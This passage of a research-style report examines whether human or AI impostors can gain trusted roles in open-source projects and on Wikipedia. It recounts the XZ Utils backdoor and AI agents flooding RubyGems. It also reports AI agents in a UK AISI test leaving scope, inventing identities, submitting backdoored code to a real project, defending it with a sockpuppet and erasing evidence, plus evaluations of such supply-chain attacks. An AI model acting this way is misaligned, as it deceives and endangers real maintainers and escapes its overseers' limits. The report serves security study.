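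RubyGems stopped accepting new users on 12 May. According to status notices copied by IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages, the flood had stopped by early 13 May. By then, RubyGems had blocked the accounts responsible and removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on 16 May, after tightening its limits on new accounts. Existing users could install and publish packages throughout, and SecurityWeek reported that the attackers had not compromised any existing package.

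Socket found that one group of the packages contained calendars, agendas and other meeting papers from three London councils, which anyone could already read online. At first, the company wasn't sure whether it was looking at spam, a badly behaved scraper or a deliberate test of the registry. In September, Kitts and colleagues suggested that agents with research tasks were using RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, to fetch web pages.

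Some of the packages were more dangerous. At least six tried to obtain other users' publishing keys through a flaw that RubyGems had not yet fixed, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026). With those keys, an intruder could have published under the names of people others already trusted. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts succeeded.

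The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's varies in strength. Hundreds of package names contained "oai", and 15 packages listed it as the author. Anyone can type those letters, so they prove little on their own. Kitts and colleagues also ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them entirely AI-generated. This suggests that a language model wrote them but doesn't show whose model it was.

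The similarity to an earlier case is better evidence. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents took over a little-used German programming wiki as a message board. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the researchers, who compared the two cases and found that a batch of packages from June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The packages from the May flood fetched different files, but the files were similar and the methods were the same. In addition, 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. In a blog post about the report, Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, considered this overlap the most convincing part of the case.

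OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and retrieve public information, which it described as part of benign tasks. RubyGems, however, considered the available evidence insufficient to establish whether AI agents had created or published the packages, The Pioneer reports. It is safe to say that OpenAI's agents used the registry, and likely that they caused most of the May flood. Their reasons are less clear, because the researchers had the packages but no record of the agents' reasoning.

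Even if the agents meant no harm, they shut honest newcomers out of RubyGems for about four days and took up many hours of its security team's time. The maintainers had to treat the flood as an attack because they could not tell what it was for. Willison was most troubled that OpenAI had apparently gone four months without telling RubyGems about its part. He wrote that the company had either failed to find the episode in its own logs or found it and kept quiet.

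Larger organisations can at least investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Thirty edits would be negligible on Wikipedia, but a site like that may have only one person to notice and undo them.

### How overload could help an impostor

The resilience argument depends on reviewers paying attention, and overload reduces the attention they can give. A reviewer with ten hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 20 changes, but only six minutes on each of 100. In the earlier example, three reviewers who each caught half of all harmful changes let through one in eight. If overworked reviewers each caught only a fifth, about half would get through. The project would still have three reviewers and a complete public history, so its safeguards would look the same from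 outside.

Overload also makes projects more eager for help. Stewart Scott points out that the busiest maintainers have the strongest reason to accept a helper and the least time to vet one. This matters more when agents create much of the workload. An AI-run account that patiently sorts bug reports is most welcome where other people's agents have created the backlog, so its operator could take advantage of the overload without causing it. Neither the Wikimedia Foundation nor RubyGems reported anyone doing this.

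Overload could also make infiltration harder. Volunteers who have spent a month cleaning up after agents may become suspicious of every polite stranger, and some projects now limit what newcomers can submit. Both would make it harder for an impostor to gain a trusted role, though honest beginners would face the same barriers. Whether overload helps infiltrators on balance probably depends on whether a project responds by lowering its standards for new helpers or by turning them away.

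Those who fear infiltration can accept nearly all of this and still disagree about which danger is greater. A flood is obvious. RubyGems noticed the packages within about a day and stopped them soon afterwards, and Wikimedia's engineers had charts of failing queries to work from. A well-run impostor would produce no such visible signs. Hundreds of the RubyGems packages had what looks like their maker's initials in their names. The agents on the German wiki did try to hide from its moderators, but Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half of their account names referred to OpenAI. We can learn from these incidents what careless operators can cause, but little about what a careful one could achieve.

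Those who see overload as the greater danger have a strong reply, which is that it has already done harm. Maintainers have lost working days to agents that only needed a way to fetch a web page, while AI-run administrators are still a prediction. In practice, a small project has to choose which danger to guard against, because the hours its volunteers spend investigating a helpful newcomer leave them less time for the queue.

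## Can a patient impostor reach a trusted role? The human record

Patient impostors have reached trusted roles in software projects and on Wikipedia. The best-documented cases all began before language models could have done the work, so they show what people could do with ordinary effort. They also show what other contributors noticed and how long it took them.

### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Lasse Collin was still maintaining XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby, more than a decade after he had helped create the compression tool. On 29 October someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, adding a small settings file for text editors. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the episode from public emails and code, describes the patch as innocuous. A month later Tan sent a fix for a build problem, and more harmless patches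 followed.

Tan's account on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, dated from January 2021. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, reports that Tan also worked on other projects and wrote more than 500 patches in all, so anyone who looked up the newcomer would have found a busy and competent programmer.

In April 2022 a user called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Tan's patches was taking too long. Collin had already accepted four others. In May a second user, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow, said Tan had been helping him privately, and suggested that Tan might take on a bigger role.

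The complaints then got harsher. Kumar wrote in June that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry, and in the same message asked why Collin didn't hand part of the project to someone else. The next day Kumar publicly asked Tan why he couldn't commit the changes directly. A week later Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

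Collin raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the complaints. Tan's useful work may have been enough to persuade him, and the complaints may only have brought the handover forward.

The evidence that Kumar and Ens were sockpuppets is circumstantial. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen data. Securelist found similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages from Tan, Kumar and Ens. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that encryption keys for some of the accounts dated from the day of their first post or a few days before, although people can make new keys for old addresses. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the outlet that the pattern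 looked like a network of false accounts but could still be coincidence. Together, these signs make coincidence hard to believe.

Collin transferred control in stages. He added Tan to the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022 and had bug reports sent to both of them from November. By 30 December, 14 months after sending the first patch, Tan was adding changes to the project directly. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and then did almost a year of ordinary maintenance.

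On 24 February 2024 Tan published a release containing a backdoor. It was designed to let the attacker run any command on certain Linux machines through SSH, the standard tool for remote login, without logging in. Tan then pressed a developer of Fedora, a popular version of Linux, to adopt the new release. A user called Hans Jansen asked Debian, another version, to do the same. Jansen had otherwise appeared only once, in 2023, to contribute a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. More new accounts turned up to support him. When a Debian contributor objected to bringing in such large changes this way, one of these accounts replied within hours that fixing the bug mattered more than debating policy.

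Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while trying to make his computer run faster. He noticed a program using more processing power than it should and traced the cause to XZ Utils. He warned the public on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. By then the compromised code had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, though not the stable versions that most users run. Freund could examine the code once he was suspicious because it was open, but it had been open to everyone for a month before a performance problem gave someone a reason to look.

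Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Tan made the malicious changes at different hours from the earlier work, which could mean haste, a team, or a second person using the account. Securelist considers three explanations. A small team may have run the whole operation, one person may have run it using several identities, or a team may have manipulated an honest contributor who had earned the role into misusing it in early 2024. If the last is right, xz is an example of corrupting an insider and is much less relevant to screening newcomers. But that would require the pressure from Kumar and Ens to have been coincidental, so slow infiltration remains the better explanation.

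### Wifione, and then Lourdes

The Wikipedia account Wifione became active in 2009, around the time Careers360, an Indian education magazine, started publishing articles critical of the Indian Institute of Planning and Management (IIPM). IIPM was an unaccredited business school that charged up to $15,000 for its courses. Andreas Kolbe, an experienced Wikipedia editor, told Newsweek in 2015 that Wifione volunteered for dull administrative jobs, praised the project and was always polite. The community made the account an administrator. Kolbe said administrators have a large advantage in disputes because other editors tend to assume they are "good guys".

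From then on, Wifione seemed mainly interested in the article on IIPM. The account removed links to critical reporting, including an investigation by another magazine, The Caravan. The article also came to state falsely that Careers360's publisher, Mahesh Peri, had lost libel cases to the school's dean, and it prominently featured a favourable newspaper piece that Peri said was paid advertising. According to the Indian news site Scroll.in, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee later found that Wifione had added criticism of two other Indian institutions and removed praise of them.

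Some of the students who relied on the article had few other sources of information. Peri estimated that Wikipedia's slowness to act had "messed up perhaps 15,000 students' lives". This was a guess, the school was suing him, and many of those students might have enrolled anyway. But the Delhi High Court found in 2014 that IIPM's promises were misleading, so the claims Wifione protected did harm students.

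Other editors noticed the bias years before anyone stopped it. In 2011 another administrator, Utkarshraj Atmaram, pointed out the slant in Wifione's edits. Because Atmaram was studying at a competing school and edited under his real name, other editors accused him of bias, and he withdrew. Administrators suspended a second critic, who kept trying to add unflattering press coverage, for focusing too much on one article. Anonymity protected Wifione, because nobody could look up the account's own conflict of interest.

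Wikipediocracy, a website that criticises Wikipedia, published an analysis of Wifione's edits in December 2013. A month later Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said it would be best if Wifione did not come back, but the Arbitration Committee did not rule until February 2015. Wifione gave up the administrator role three days before the committee decided to remove it. The Signpost reported that by 11 February ten arbitrators had also voted for a ban of at least a year. The committee then made the ban indefinite.

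Every edit Wifione made was in the public record that the resilience argument relies on, and critics cited those edits. The account still lasted almost four years after Atmaram's complaint. Roger Davies, a committee member, told Newsweek that the pattern was visible only in "the aggregate view, taken over many years". Volunteers usually judge edits one at a time, and each removal of a source could be defended on its own.

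Wifione may also have been a returning user. The committee suspected that the account belonged to a group of sockpuppets run by someone administrators had suspended in 2008. Scroll.in puts the group at 41 accounts, while Newsweek reports that the committee believed Wifione had at one time operated more than 60. Nobody has proved who ran the accounts, and Scroll.in found no evidence tying IIPM or its dean to Wifione.

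Wifione's operator began editing again at the end of 2015, about ten months after the ban, with an account now called Lourdes. The community made Lourdes an administrator early in 2018, three years after the ban. That December, Lourdes ran for the Arbitration Committee, where a seat would have given access to private information about other users. The candidate statement, *Arbitration Committee Elections December 2018/Candidates/Lourdes/Statement* (Lourdes, 2018), listed one featured article (Wikipedia's highest grade), several other well-rated pages and some software tools for editors. In it, Lourdes admitted to unspecified past mistakes and disclosed three alternative accounts, but not Wifione.

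Lourdes did not win a seat but remained an administrator for more than five years. In 2022, Lourdes attracted attention by unblocking another administrator, Athaenara, according to The Signpost. Athaenara had posted a comment so outrageous that a colleague assumed someone had stolen her account and blocked it. The unblock had little lasting effect because the Arbitration Committee soon removed Athaenara's powers. In November 2023, while the committee was considering a complaint about Lourdes's own conduct, the account's operator admitted to having been Wifione.

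The Lourdes case is stronger evidence about regaining trust than about misusing it. No known campaign by Lourdes matches what Wifione did for IIPM, and the operator may simply have missed being a Wikipedia administrator. But the community's checks had already failed to stop the operator from becoming an administrator again, and the operator could then have tried to resume the old work or sell the account.

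### Eostrix

On 1 October 2019, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned an editor called Icewhiz for harassing other editors outside the site, The Signpost reported. About two weeks later, someone registered the account Eostrix, which made 22,000 edits over the next two years.

Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021) preserves the discussion. Early in 2021, Eostrix asked an established administrator, HJ Mitchell, for a nomination. He advised Eostrix to get more experience, especially in writing articles. Eostrix did so, came back with an article that had passed a quality review, and won his support. A second administrator, Girth Summit, knew the account from its reports on improper usernames and suspected sockpuppets, and added that the project badly needed new administrators.

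Eostrix gave long, careful answers to questions from voters. When asked about an old dispute, the candidate expressed regret for pressing an argument until an honest editor lost his temper and got blocked. Eostrix also said that seeing deleted pages would help in "detecting abuse patterns between accounts", and that it had registered no other accounts.

Many voters relied on other people's judgement. Five of the first 17 supporters mentioned the nominators as a reason, and several others said only that they had seen Eostrix around and liked its work. This is a sensible way to save time, and it usually works, but it means that the 123 votes in favour represented far fewer than 123 independent checks. An impostor who convinces two respected administrators can therefore convince everyone else much more easily.

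The Arbitration Committee blocked Eostrix as a sockpuppet of Icewhiz three days into the seven-day vote, when the count was 123 in favour and one against. *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) reported that one committee member had long been pursuing the suspicion and that the candidacy made it urgent. Another member, Beeblebrox, said the attempt would probably have worked without that colleague's persistence.

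The committee's decision was not unanimous. Few editors doubted it, but they had to take most of it on trust because the committee published little of its evidence. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny the accusation to The Signpost. Members of an outside discussion site pointed out that both accounts wrote "all be it" for "albeit". The mistake is rare, so it is some evidence that the same person ran both accounts, but it is not proof.

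Two comments on the article by Artoria2e5 and colleagues estimate how much work the operator put in. John Broughton assumed two minutes for each of the 22,000 edits, which comes to more than 700 hours. Onceinawhile replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that automated tools had helped with 84% of those. The remaining article edits came to 48 hours at the same rate. That figure is certainly too low, because it leaves out the 13,500 edits to discussions, reports and other pages, where Eostrix earned much of its reputation.

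Even 700 hours over two years is about seven hours a week, roughly what a keen hobbyist spends. A company or government could have paid someone to do that long before AI existed, so cheap AI labour matters less for a single attempt to gain a trusted role on Wikipedia than for many attempts at once.

### The four accounts side by side

| Account | Time invested | Work done | Role reached | Known harm | How others found out |
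|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 14 months to direct control of the code; 29 months to discovery | More than 500 patches in several projects | Co-maintainer of XZ Utils | Backdoor in test versions of Linux | A developer investigated an unexpected slowdown |
| Wifione | 2009 to 2015 | Routine administration and discussion | Wikipedia administrator | Years of slanted coverage that helped a school mislead students | Editors' complaints, a critical website, then an arbitration case |
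| Lourdes | About two years to the role; nearly eight in all | A featured article, other well-rated pages and editing tools | Wikipedia administrator | One disputed unblock; nothing known on Wifione's scale | The operator admitted it |
| Eostrix | Two years | 22,000 edits, many with automated tools | None, though the vote stood at 123 to 1 | Volunteers' time | One arbitrator pursued a suspicion |

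The software project was the quickest route to a trusted role, as one would expect when one exhausted man made the decision. Wikipedia's election took longer to reach but was not much harder to win.

### Looking for administrators nobody caught

All four accounts attracted individual attention. A search of all administrators' behaviour might find others who did not. In *Manipulation among the arbiters of collective intelligence* (2016), Das, Lavoie and Magdon-Ismail looked for people who changed what they edited once they became administrators. They used the Clustered Controversy score, which they had introduced in *Pushing Your Point of View* (2011).

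The score depends on how much of an editor's work goes to controversial pages and how closely those pages are related. If two editors each make half their edits to controversial articles, one across fifty unrelated subjects and the other on a single territorial conflict, the second gets a higher score. This is meant to separate people who keep pushing a point of view from those who go wherever there is an argument to calm down. The 2011 paper found that the score helped to predict which editors administrators would block, so it seems to capture some kind of troublesome behaviour.

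The researchers then compared editors' scores before and after promotion. A surprisingly large number began to concentrate on a particular controversial topic after becoming administrators. In a 2013 conference version of the study, Das and colleagues reported that a higher fraction than expected had raised their scores sharply soon after election, and suggested that some might have sought the role to promote their views.

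The 2011 paper was more reassuring, concluding that such behaviour "is not rampant" and that promoted administrators tend to be more stable than comparable editors. The two findings are compatible, because most administrators could be more stable than comparable editors while a minority changes abruptly. Neither shows how many impostors there were.

An administrator's score might jump for several innocent reasons. Controversial pages need more blocks and more protection, so a new administrator who helps with them will spend more time there. An administrator who settles one dispute in a topic will often get requests to settle the next. Events in the news can also set off disputes about a subject. Many honest candidates avoid arguments in the months before a vote, since every argument can lose them support, and then return to the subjects they care about.

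That last explanation also describes what an infiltrator would do. An editor who strategically hides strong opinions to win an election may still intend to follow every rule afterwards. The score can't distinguish that editor from an infiltrator because it measures where people edit, not whether their edits are fair.

It would probably miss some real impostors too. An administrator who kept up a wide range of ordinary work and intervened only in one rare decision would show little change, and so would someone protecting a company whose article few people argue about.

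Das and colleagues also tested whether voters could have spotted the suspicious administrators in advance. Neither the candidates' editing history nor their vote totals helped, but a measure that gave more weight to influential voters did. Eostrix's near-unanimous support shows how little the total can reveal, but some of those supporters were influential, so giving them more weight might not have helped.

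### Can anyone estimate the success rate?

The success rate would be the number of impostors who reached a trusted role divided by the number who tried, but neither number is known. Overlooking successful impostors makes infiltration look harder than it is, while overlooking people who gave up, or whom administrators blocked early as ordinary sockpuppets, makes it look easier.

Besides Wifione and Lourdes, at least two other people held high office on English Wikipedia while concealing an earlier account. *Law affair* (Lokshin, 2009) reports that the administrator Law was a sockpuppet of an editor called the_undertow, and that numerous administrators apparently knew. This came out after Law lifted a colleague's block and the two went to arbitration. *Beeblebrox ejected from Arbitration Committee following posts on Wikipediocracy* (Sdkb, Bri and Andreas, 2023) recalls that the arbitrator Sam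 Blacketer resigned in 2009 over an undisclosed earlier account. Nobody has shown that either man planned to misuse his role.

That makes four known accounts. If half of all such administrators eventually get caught, there have been about eight. If one in twenty does, there have been about 80, which would still be less than 5% of the 1,746 administrators WereSpielChequers counted in 2010. We can't tell from the known cases which figure is closer. Tonda Vejvancicky, a veteran editor, told Newsweek there could be many more cases like Wifione's, but he was giving an opinion rather than a count.

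These cases came to light through a slow computer, a confession, a persistent arbitrator and a quarrel over an unblock. Those are not dependable ways to find impostors, but they don't necessarily support the higher figure. The list includes only people who reached or nearly reached a trusted role. They had already got past the routine checks, so something unusual had to expose them. Routine checks may stop many others early, and those people would never appear in the list.

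Attempts are even harder to count. Wikipedia's administrators constantly block sockpuppets, and few of the operators explain what they wanted to achieve. Plans occasionally become public. Das and colleagues mention one by CAMERA, an American pro-Israel media-monitoring group, to have its members made administrators. Group cases, such as the 2021 infiltration of Chinese Wikipedia described in Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021), are also hard to include in a count of individuals.

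The xz backdoor is the one famous case in software of an impostor reaching a trusted role, and the number of failed attempts is unknown. Securelist reports that soon after the backdoor was discovered, OpenSSF identified similar approaches to other projects and concluded that xz was probably not an isolated case. Those are only the attempts that somebody noticed, and a patient impostor who had not yet done anything wrong would look exactly like a good contributor.

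A better estimate would require an audit of a random sample of people in trusted roles, using a method that can detect careful impostors. After the Eostrix case, several editors proposed checking the connection data of every candidate for adminship. Others objected that this would invade privacy and, more importantly, would not have exposed Eostrix. Researchers have begun to look for alternatives. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025), for example, examines whether contribution data could reveal personas like Jia Tan.

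The argument about AI depends heavily on the missing success rate. If each of an operator's hundred independent accounts has a 1% chance of success, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, that falls to about 10%, and if each has a one-in-ten chance, at least one success is almost certain. The human record is compatible with either the lowest or the highest of these rates, and an AI-run account might do better or worse than a person.

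## Can AI accounts pass as ordinary contributors?

An AI-run account would have to hide its aims, as Jia Tan and Lourdes did, and also hide that an AI was running it. Whether it could "pass" depends on which of three things people mean by the word: that a project accepts one of the account's contributions, that other members take it for a person, or that they keep trusting it for months.

A maintainer who reads a two-line fix judges the fix and may never wonder who wrote it, so an agent can get its work accepted without convincing anyone that it is human. Even an agent that fools everyone it talks to may never gain a trusted role, just as many human newcomers never do. To gain one, an agent that hides what it is must earn lasting trust by doing good work and keeping up a believable persona for as long as the other members are watching.

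### Accepted work: Kai Gritun

Kai Gritun, the AI agent that emailed the PouchDB maintainer Nolan Lawson, shows how quickly an AI account can accumulate accepted work. Its GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. Gooding reported in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* that within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories (a repository holds a project's code). Maintainers accepted several of them in major projects, including Nx, which helps developers manage large codebases, and a set of extra rules for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for mistakes.

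The agent's code went into 22 of the 95 repositories. That is a much lower success rate than the 84% that Watanabe and colleagues found when developers chose what to send, although some of Kai Gritun's pull requests may still have been waiting for review. The low rate did the agent little harm, because its email to Lawson mentioned only accepted work.

The account did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI, according to Gooding, whereas the email to Lawson did so in its opening words. Some of the maintainers who reviewed its code may have taken the account for a person, and others may not have thought about it, but we can't tell which from the acceptances.

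The agent also did not try to become a regular contributor to any project. It opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, so nearly every maintainer dealt with it only once. This builds a record that looks good at a glance but gives nobody a reason to trust the account with anything important. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent emailed maintainers to ask for paid work and offered services related to cryptocurrency. Its operator may have wanted customers more than a maintainer's powers.

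### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

An agent called TomWikiAssist had less success on Wikipedia. It started editing in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, according to *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia. It created several articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's own blog, where it listed three that it had written: Long Bets (a site for public wagers about the distant future), Constitutional AI (a way of training a language model on written principles) and Scalable Oversight (research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check).

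The Wikipedian considered the Long Bets article a competent summary that might get past a casual reviewer but not an expert. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March. The account edited no faster than a person would, so its pace did not reveal that it was AI-run, and some editors doubted that Wikipedia's rule against "bot-like editing" would cover it.

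The agent admitted it was an AI soon after the volunteers challenged it. It said that it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act by itself. It also added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and that it took responsibility for checking its sources. The admission didn't help, because Wikipedia forbids using a language model to write new articles from scratch. One editor posted text designed to make Claude-based systems stop, and the agent went quiet. Another editor then blocked the account.

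Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the agent had been for. (Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page.) The agent replied at length the next day and gave what it said was its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. Someone posted the stopping text again, but this time it had no effect.

Instead, the agent wrote a formal complaint about the editor. It cited Wikipedia's civility rules because the editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also argued that the stopping text was harassment, and that asking who its operator was amounted to an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing the complaint in the proper place, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. An administrator then stopped it from editing its talk page as well, so it continued in a blog post called "The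 Interrogation". There it accepted that the block was fair but described the editors who had questioned it as hostile. It did not mention its complaint.

The complaint shows that an agent can know the rules without knowing how to behave. The agent could name the right policies and apply them fluently to its own situation. But it had published its operator's name without being asked, which may have broken a Wikipedia rule, and then objected to questions about who the operator was. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in human newcomers who used chatbots. A candidate for administrator who argued the way the agent did would lose votes quickly.

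It isn't clear how far a person directed all this. The agent wrote of its articles, "I chose them", but a language model's account of its own choices is weak evidence. The editor named in the complaint found signs in the public history of the agent's code that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts to stop the agent. If that is right, a person knew about the first attempt and wanted the agent to be able to continue. That person may or may not have asked for the complaint. The Wikipedian had contacted someone believed to be the operator, but had received no answer when the post appeared.

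Some editors suspected that a person was pretending to be an AI. One of them said that Wikipedia should respond the same way in either case. Whether the agent was real does affect what we can learn from the case, but the code history and the effect of the stopping text both suggest that it was.

TomWikiAssist was a weak test of deception because it admitted to being an AI as soon as the subject came up. It also wrote new articles, which are unusually exposed because volunteers review every one, whereas they may only glance at a corrected footnote. Eostrix and Wifione built much of their reputations on routine jobs, and an agent that did the same would have given reviewers much less prose to judge.

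A less open account, HermeneuticMind, appeared soon afterwards. On 19 March, editors reported that it was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles, hiding where it connected from and ignoring warnings. It stopped when they raised the matter, and an administrator blocked it. According to The Wikipedian, neither account was hard to catch. In a long discussion about AI agents, one editor bet that any participant could build one that would edit Wikipedia undetected. The two known cases can't show whether that editor was right, because editors wouldn't know about an agent that had escaped detection.

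### An unplanned test on a real project

The closest thing so far to an AI version of Jia Tan was an accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, was running an exercise in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents went outside the bounds of the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run.

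Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI did not offer them as a comparison or establish that the conditions matched. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent pursuing one plan.

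The conditions made misbehaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The public could not use either model in this configuration. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

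In the most serious run, an agent using Mythos 5 got stuck and searched the internet for anything connected with the simulated network. It found a real open-source project and wrongly concluded that a machine in the test downloaded software from it. The agent reasoned that this machine would install harmful code if the project accepted it. The project's developers had no connection with AISI. The agent researched them, invented an identity and sent them a pull request with a working bug fix and hidden malicious code.

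Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters reporting, identifies him and the project, myNetwork. The agent denied the accusation in a reply that Constantin quotes ("I don't think your warning is fair") and altered its earlier work to remove the evidence.

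The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as someone who used the software. This account wrote that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway. According to The Hacker News, the attempt lasted 34 hours, during which the agent replaced its harmful code twice after people on the thread objected to it.

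AISI learned of the attempt separately, when its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. Staff found the pull request and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were watchful. For example, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

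The agent failed to get its work accepted, and it is hard to say whether it passed for a person. Demir objected to what the code would do, and his objection would have applied equally to the same code from a human. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that anyone exposed the agent by recognising it as an AI. That is mildly worrying for projects that hope to spot agents by their manner, but it also means that a careful reader could find the problem in the code without knowing that an AI had sent it.

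The agent was a clumsy infiltrator. Jia Tan's supporters spoke up only after Tan had done months of useful work, but here a supporter with no history turned up within a day or two to defend a newcomer whom someone had already accused. The agent had a task to finish and no reason to wait, whereas a patient human would probably have given up on the project after the first accusation, or never have attached harmful code to a first contribution.

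A false identity can outlast the agent that invented it. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left directions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

Whether the agent believed it was dealing with real people matters to the charge of deception. In its notes, it called them "personas", as if AISI had made them up for the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly the agent believed the people were invented and whether that belief made any difference.

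A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so on long tasks an agent regularly replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code, added statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 more turns. A separate program simulated responses from the outside world, so the model could not reach anyone. The researchers also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real and whether the attack was allowed.

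With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but even with 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would do harm. Only Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not.

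Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that the ones the models used always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go ahead. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a push to finish the assigned task, but acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence about the cause.

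So the agent may well have been pretending to be human to someone it had decided was a machine. That makes its intentions less clear, but the maintainer would have received the same messages either way. The incident also changes the threat model a little, because no operator wanted a trusted role. An open project could face invented identities and a planted supporter because somebody gave an agent a hard, unrelated task and left it connected to the internet.

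### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated projects

One incident can't show how common this behaviour is, so AISI built a larger test that simulated everything outside the model. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a language model. Each scenario gave the model under test a difficult hacking challenge, a list of permitted targets, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and what looked like an open internet connection. Another language model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, played the websites and the software maintainers. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the developer's filters off.

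They then recorded how far the model went. The stages were looking into an outside project, writing and testing harmful code, creating a false identity, trying to influence a human reviewer and, finally, trying to deliver the code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account, so the figures might have been higher with more time.

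These attacks involved more varied social tactics than the July incident, and nobody had suggested any of them to Astra. It sometimes submitted harmless changes before the harmful one, which is a small-scale form of slow infiltration. It also tried again under new names, gave misleading explanations of its changes and posted comments from false accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

Clear instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour in early trials, Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in four of 49. Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of its runs on these scenarios. The reply was always the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated that as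 approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic.

Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models, including slightly higher figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also looked at the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning for not carrying out an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
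| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
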